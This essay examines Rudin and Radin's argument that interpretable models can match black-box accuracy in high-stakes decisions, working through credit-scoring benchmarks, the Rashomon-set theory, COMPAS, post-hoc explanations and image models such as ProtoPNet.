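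Of every 1,000 people in the data, about 520 defaulted and 480 repaid. With a cut-off at a 50% risk of default, the Duke model would approve 113 of the defaulters and refuse 145 of the people who repaid. The better neural network would approve 117 and refuse 136. So the network would approve nine or ten more people who repaid and three or four more defaulters. This makes it more accurate, but accuracy counts both mistakes equally. If a default costs the lender more than about three times what a good loan earns, the network would be less profitable than the Duke model at this cut-off. A lender could choose a different cut-off, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

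The even split between outcomes is also artificial. Sudjianto and Burakov attribute it to how FICO sampled the data, and the file contains exactly 5,000 people who repaid, which suggests that someone chose the number. In a portfolio where 5% of borrowers default, the same error rates would give the network 19 more good customers per 1,000 applicants and less than one extra defaulter. That gain would be worthwhile under almost any assumptions about costs. A lender would need to run this calculation on its own applicants, because the HELOC figures alone can't show whether it would benefit.

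### Other credit data and other tables

TabArena offers a better test of Rudin's claim about most tabular data because it includes an interpretable competitor, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). An EBM learns a curve for each feature, plus joint effects for some pairs of features, and adds them together. A person can plot every part, although the result is much less compact than a scorecard.

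On the HELOC data, Erickson and colleagues report a tuned AUC of 0.799 for the EBM, compared with 0.799 for LightGBM, 0.798 for CatBoost and 0.797 for XGBoost, all three of which are boosted-tree methods. This is a cleaner result than the Duke team's because Erickson and colleagues tried 200 random settings for each method and had no additive model of their own to promote.

Across all 51 datasets the EBM does worse. The benchmark rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. The EBM has 1292 and the top model, a neural network, has 1569, a gap at which the EBM would lose about five comparisons out of six. Elo counts wins and ignores their size, however, and the size varies enormously:

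| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit cards | AUC | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.796 |
| Customer churn | AUC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Diamond prices | Error | 1,143 | 612 | 510 |
| Noise from an airfoil | Error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for error. On the two credit datasets, the EBM is within a point of the best model. On the airfoil data, which record the sound of a wing section in moving air, its error is almost twice as large as the best model's. This shows that interpretable models, at least additive ones, are sometimes less accurate.

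Many studies measure how much less accurate interpretable models are by comparing a black box with plain logistic regression. On the Taiwanese data, that comparison (using the linear column) would give a difference of more than four points, but the EBM, which is also interpretable, recovers nearly all of it.

The black boxes have also improved since 2018. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data, which did not include HELOC. TabPFN-3 performed best, with an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best conventional method. TabPFN-3 is a network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables. It takes a lender's past cases as input and makes predictions without further training.

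TabPFN-3 and CatBoost had a smaller lead over logistic regression when defaults were rare. In a test on six large datasets where 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% remained, logistic regression (0.689) overtook CatBoost (0.683), though TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right. This matters little for ranking applicants, but a bank would have to correct the probabilities before using them to set aside money for losses.

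Baesens and colleagues did not include an EBM or any other modern additive model, so we can't know from their benchmark how much of TabPFN-3's lead such a model would close. Going by TabArena, additive models roughly match boosted trees on credit data, which would put them a point or two behind the best black box of 2026. The claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy on most tabular data was a fair summary for lending in 2018, but they probably now lose a little, often too little to detect on one dataset.

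### Why accurate simple models might be common

Rudin's lab has a theoretical reason to expect results like the one on FICO's data. It starts from the Rashomon set, the set of all models in a class that are about as accurate as the best one:

$$\{\,f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\varepsilon\,\}$$

where L̂ is the loss on the training data, *f̂* is the model with the lowest loss and ε is the tolerance. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), argue that when this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

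Suppose one model in 1,000 in the whole class belongs to the Rashomon set, and 5,000 of the models are simple. If the simple models were like random draws from the class, the chance that none of them is accurate would be 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. If only one model in a million were accurate, that chance would be 99.5%. So the argument depends on the share of models that are accurate, which the authors call the Rashomon ratio.

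Nobody can count the models in a realistic class, so the paper suggests checking indirectly, by trying several methods and seeing whether they perform about equally well. On the HELOC data, boosted trees, neural networks and additive models all reach an AUC of about 0.80.

The lab attributes the often large ratio to noise. Many defaults result from events that credit files don't record, such as illness or divorce, so people with identical records have different outcomes. The rows of FICO's data that contain only the code −9 are an extreme case. Davis and colleagues found that slightly more than half of these applicants defaulted, and no model can distinguish them from the rest.

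In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), Semenova, Rudin and colleagues explain how this could enlarge the ratio. Noisy outcomes make complex models generalize badly. When analysts see this in validation, they switch to a simpler class, where a larger share of the models are accurate. The TabArena results fit this account. The EBM nearly ties when the outcome is a person's behaviour, but falls far behind on the airfoil dataset, where physics largely determines the outcome.

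The theory's main condition is that the simple models are spread widely enough through the larger class for some of them to be in the Rashomon set. Real simple models are not random draws, so they may not meet this condition. If an outcome depends on a complicated interaction between features, every additive model could miss it, however many there are. Similar scores from several methods are also only a hint, because all the methods might be missing the same pattern.

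Even when the conditions hold, the conclusion is weaker than "no tradeoff". The definition allows a loss of ε, and a large lender may care about a loss that a researcher would treat as zero. "Simple" here refers to a mathematical property, such as having few terms, so a simple model can still rely on an opaque input like the External Risk Estimate. Finally, a good simple model still has to be found. Finding the best short rule list or whole-number scorecard is computationally hard in general, whereas XGBoost with default settings trains in about two seconds per thousand rows in Erickson and colleagues' benchmark.

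## Rudin and Radin's argument, premise by premise

Rudin and Radin begin with a vote at the Montréal workshop where FICO announced its results. The audience had to imagine needing surgery for a tumor. A human surgeon could explain everything about the operation but had a 15% chance of causing death. A robot had a 2% chance of failure but would not answer questions. All but one of the people who raised their hands chose the robot.

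Rudin and Radin don't dispute that the robot is the obvious choice on those numbers, but they object to the options because nobody had said why the robot must be a black box. A robot that could communicate might even be safer, for example because a patient could tell it about a clotting disorder. They also question whether the two percentages would hold for any particular group of patients.

The story shows how people can assume the tradeoff when they pose a question, without arguing for it. It doesn't show that the tradeoff is false, since nobody has built an interpretable robot that fails only 2% of the time. Rudin and Radin's main evidence against the tradeoff is the Duke credit model. They add that post-hoc explanations can misrepresent a black box, that opacity hides mistakes, and that much of black boxes' popularity comes from training, habit and commercial secrecy.

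### What the rule demands

ArnoldIT's *Why Black Boxes in Smart Software?* (2020) quotes Rudin and Radin's conclusion that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be built. They then make a stronger suggestion: "It is possible that an interpretable model can always be constructed". The Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary line omits "possible" and presents this as the main thrust of the essay. But their rule doesn't depend on the suggestion. If every interpretable model were less accurate than a black box on even one task, the suggestion would be false, and the rule would allow a black box for that task.

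The rule is therefore milder than the essay's tone suggests. Accuracy comes first, and interpretability decides only between equally accurate models. If every available robot surgeon were opaque, following the rule would still mean choosing the robot.

Rudin and Radin's proposal is hard to apply as written, because a hospital or lender can't prove that no interpretable model could ever be built. An earlier version, in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would ban a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists. Rudin adds that selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), calls the proposal interesting but points out that someone has to specify how to demonstrate accuracy. Rudin's paper also makes a weaker proposal that seems more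 practical. Organizations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The rule also needs a margin for what counts as "the same accuracy." If that phrase is taken strictly, the rule exempts any black box that leads by a tenth of a point, and the best black boxes of 2026 probably lead by more than that on credit data. Choosing a margin means deciding how much accuracy to give up for an understandable model, which is a tradeoff, although a much smaller one than the choice between 15% and 2%.

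### How far one contest generalizes

FICO's dataset, with its ready-made, meaningful features, is close to the best case for an interpretable model. Rudin and Radin's other main example is a rule for predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. They report that on data from Broward County, Florida, the rule is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use.

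The COMPAS example strengthens the argument because it comes from another field and uses a far simpler model than Duke's. But the data are also a noisy table about human behavior, and matching COMPAS shows only that COMPAS is no better than a model with three conditions. Some other black box might be better than that model.

People sympathetic to Rudin have made the same complaint. *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a post by a data practitioner, calls the essay hyperbolic and prefers Rudin's more careful tutorial, which says that methods tend to perform similarly "if tuned properly" and given suitable inputs. Rich Caruana, who helped develop the Explainable Boosting Machine, opposes black boxes in medicine as firmly as Rudin does but still accepts the tradeoff. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he says that developers must often trade accuracy against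 intelligibility, which limits how accurate a model they can safely use in healthcare. The word "often" in Rudin and Radin's premise is defensible for tabular data like FICO's, but their evidence doesn't support it much beyond that.

### Can an explanation be partial and still true?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong." Her reasoning is that an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. Since the explanation doesn't match completely, it must be wrong somewhere.

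An explanation can also match a model's predictions for the wrong reasons. A black box might flag every defendant with more than three prior arrests and not use race at all. If 450 of the 500 defendants in one racial group had that many arrests, compared with 50 of the 500 in another, the explanation "flag everyone in the first group" would agree with the black box in 900 of the 1,000 cases but be completely wrong about how it works.

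Something like this may have happened with COMPAS. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that race mattered even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Their model assumed that the scores change linearly with age. Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker reanalyzed the scores in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) and found that they don't seem to. Once they allowed for this, COMPAS didn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. Neither group could settle the matter, because the formula is secret.

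Rudin (2019) says in *Don't debug your black box, replace it* that such explanations can confuse people more than the black box alone. In slides for a 2021 talk at the Philadelphia Fed, she adds that explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary authority". An applicant who receives a confident list of reasons may not think to ask whether the model used them.

The "must be wrong" argument treats incomplete explanations as inaccurate, so it also rejects some that are true. Suppose a lender's black box denies an application with card balances at 66% of their limits, but approves it when the lender reruns it with balances at 40%. "You would have been approved with balances of 40%" is then exactly true about that model, although it leaves out nearly everything else. The Duke team's own summary-explanations are partial in the same way.

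Evidence also suggests that the better tools work reasonably well in lending. Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of the Stanford Graduate School of Business worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, to test several of them on credit models' predictions about individual applicants and demographic groups. Blattner said they came away "cautiously optimistic" that the right tool can handle the complexity. They also found that the more complex models predicted default more accurately and were more equal across groups, so a lender that gave up its black box might lose some fairness as well as accuracy.

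Rudin replies that even a correct explanation can omit so much that it is useless. The worry about misleading explanations is much stronger for refusal notices than for debugging. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a strange variable can use an explanation as a lead and then test the model directly. An applicant who has only a refusal letter can't test anything, and must trust both the black box and the lender's choice of explanation tool.

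### Typing errors and other hidden mistakes

COMPAS is also the main example of opacity hiding mistakes. In the Philadelphia slides, Rudin says that staff enter 137 factors by hand. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is

$$1-0.99^{137}\approx 75\%$$

The arithmetic is right, but the number of factors is disputed. The company behind COMPAS said in 2018 that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire assesses a person's needs. With six inputs, the chance falls to about 6%. That would still affect many people in a large court system, but it is a weaker claim. People outside the company can't easily check which figure is relevant, which somewhat supports Rudin's point.

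The slides also describe Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. A parole board turned him down after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show how much it had changed his score. With a published formula, he could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score himself. Typing errors can still happen with an interpretable model, but the person being scored, who has the strongest motive to find them, can check for them.

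Mayo makes a good objection that many of Rudin's examples of harm, including wrongly denied parole, seem to come from models that were secret, not from models that were too complicated. If so, publishing the formula might be enough. Because the rule covers both kinds of model, it forbids keeping a formula secret in any high-stakes use if the formula is short enough to follow, since publishing it would produce an interpretable model with exactly the same accuracy. Rudin and Radin don't draw out this odd consequence, which makes the dispute over accuracy irrelevant to simple proprietary scores.

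Other mistakes lie in the data used to test a model. In an interview with Gulan, Rudin describes a model that supposedly predicted almost perfectly whether an embryo would implant, but the data turned out to include many easy cases that needed no AI. Such cases can greatly inflate a score. Suppose a model has an AUC of only 0.60 on the embryos that doctors struggle to choose between. If 80% of the failed embryos in the test are so poor that the model always ranks them below the successful ones, its overall AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.92. An interpretable model could get the same inflated score, but its users would have a better chance of noticing that it mostly picks out hopeless cases.

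### Is it enough to test the black box?

London offers the main philosophical alternative in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilizes mood. London argues that when causes are this poorly understood, producing and verifying good results can matter more than explaining them. *Trust in AI* (2022) similarly argues that trust requires people to interact with a system and see how it performs, and that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

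London's view is compatible with Rudin and Radin's rule, which also allows choosing a black box when it is more accurate. They disagree about what it takes to verify a model, and a study of pneumonia patients shows why that is difficult. *How transparency changed over time* describes an additive model that researchers trained on 14,199 patients to help hospitals decide whom to admit first. Its plots showed that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated those patients so aggressively that more of them survived. A hospital that followed the model would have given them low priority for admission.

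An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this because the held-out patients had received the same aggressive care, so the mistake would have raised the model's score. Rudin describes the problem more generally in Duke Engineering's *Opening the Black Box*, where she says a black box may depend on variables its users don't want it to use, without their knowing.

A clinical trial could catch the mistake, because it would measure what happens when hospitals act on the predictions. Boris Babic and colleagues recommended such trials in a 2021 *Science* article that Mayo quotes at length. They agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are "fool's gold", but they conclude that regulators should test how a system performs when people use it, at least for riskier devices, and worry less about whether anyone can explain it. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued for similar validation in *The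 Lancet Digital Health*. Rudin and Radin therefore can't base their rule on distrust of explanations alone. They also need the claim that interpretable models are available.

Trials are also slow and expensive, and in the pneumonia case a trial would have found the problem by letting some asthma patients go without urgent care. Someone found it by reading the plots, without a trial. It makes sense to both run trials and inspect the model where possible. The drug comparison slightly understates the case for inspection, since nobody can rewrite aspirin to make its mechanism visible, as they might with a model.

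Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard go further than Rudin. They argue that a less accurate system may serve patients better if it is interpretable, because the benefit depends on what doctors and patients do with its output. Suppose a black box is right 90% of the time, but doctors follow it in only 70% of cases and otherwise use their own judgment, which is right 75% of the time. They would then be right in 85.5% of cases. An interpretable system that is right 88% of the time, and that doctors follow in 90% of cases, would raise that to 86.7%.

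That calculation assumes that people follow a model more when they can see inside it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw equivalent predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and people who saw either formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

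This evidence is the most awkward for Rudin and Radin's argument, because it suggests that people can trust an interpretable model too much as well. It doesn't refute the argument, because the participants were laypeople making quick estimates with little at stake, whereas specialists found the asthma error by studying a model before anyone used it. Interpretability probably helps more with that kind of audit than with catching a bad prediction in the moment. The experiment would be worth repeating with loan officers.

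### Who benefits from black boxes

If interpretable models do so well, why do so many organizations use black boxes? Rudin attributes this partly to training. "Machine learning was designed to be black box," Rudin told Quanta Magazine, and the appeal was that analysts could leave the data to the algorithm.

Rudin and Radin also write, in the passage that ArnoldIT quotes, that belief in the tradeoff has let companies sell proprietary or complicated models for tasks that very simple ones could do. IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions* quotes Rudin as saying that a prisoner may suffer for years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that built the score profits from its complexity and secrecy. Rudin compares these incentives to those of the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis.

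The profit incentive is real, but it doesn't show that black boxes are unnecessary, because companies also profit from secret products that work better than the public alternatives. A less cynical explanation is that interpretable models take more work, such as the Duke team's grouping of features by hand. Rudin accepts that this work costs money but replies that, for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time is cheaper than a flawed model. That is convincing for a national parole score, though a small lender with one analyst might reasonably disagree.

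Companies say they keep their models secret to protect intellectual property and to stop people from gaming the system, according to TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* (2020). The Duke team responds to the concern about gaming by arguing that people should have to lower their real risk to raise a well-built score. Somebody who pays bills on time and reduces card balances to get a better score has also become a safer borrower, so the lender should welcome it.

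This works only if the features cause lower risk rather than merely correlate with it. Paying down debt probably does lower risk. Raising the average age of a person's accounts may not, because a relative can add someone to an old credit card, which can raise the average without making that person more likely to repay. A lender that published its model would need to remove such features or accept some gaming, and removing them could make the model less accurate. Secrecy only partly prevents gaming, since advice on raising credit scores is widely available.

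The Duke team's reply doesn't address intellectual property. A company that must publish its formula can't stop competitors from learning from it, and may invest less in the next one. This hardly matters for a model like the three-condition rearrest rule, because a court system could commission its own. It matters more when a good model needs years of expensive data, and a publication requirement would then probably need to come with another way to pay for the work.

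### Where the argument runs out

Rudin's claim of equal accuracy is mainly about tabular data. A short list of conditions on raw pixels or words won't work, so for images her lab proposes neural networks with an interpretable structure.

Its best-known example, ProtoPNet, identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are typical parts taken from its training images. It scores how closely some patch of the photograph matches each prototype, then adds up the weighted scores for each species. A person can see, for example, that the model chose a species because the bird's head resembles the one in one training image and its wing resembles the one in another.

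The accuracy of this approach is disputed. Rudin says in her Philadelphia Fed slides that interpretable models can match black-box networks even in computer vision. But *How transparency changed over time* gives ProtoPNet's accuracy on a standard set of bird photographs as 80%, compared with 89% for the best model of 2018. The two claims rest on different comparisons. ProtoPNet's creators compared it with an ordinary network of the same basic design and found similar accuracy, and they came closer to the leading models by combining several ProtoPNets. Rudin and Radin's rule, however, requires a comparison with the best available black box, which a single ProtoPNet does not match.

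ProtoPNet is also interpretable in a weaker sense than the Duke credit model. The final sum is easy to follow, but a deep network computes the similarity scores from its internal numbers. A person can see which two patches the model matched and still not know whether it matched them on color, texture or something people can't see.

Rudin and Radin's rule permits a black box where it really is more accurate. Theodoros Evgeniou, one of Babic's co-authors, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that using only interpretable models would be "tantamount to abandoning innovation altogether", because the most accurate medical imaging depends on black boxes. If he is right about medical imaging, the rule allows black boxes there.

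The same goes for large language models. No model that a person can follow from start to finish seems to have comparable abilities, so the rule allows large language models by default for open-ended work with text. The rule still applies when a lender uses one to score a table of credit records, because the lender can measure the difference between it and an existing interpretable model.
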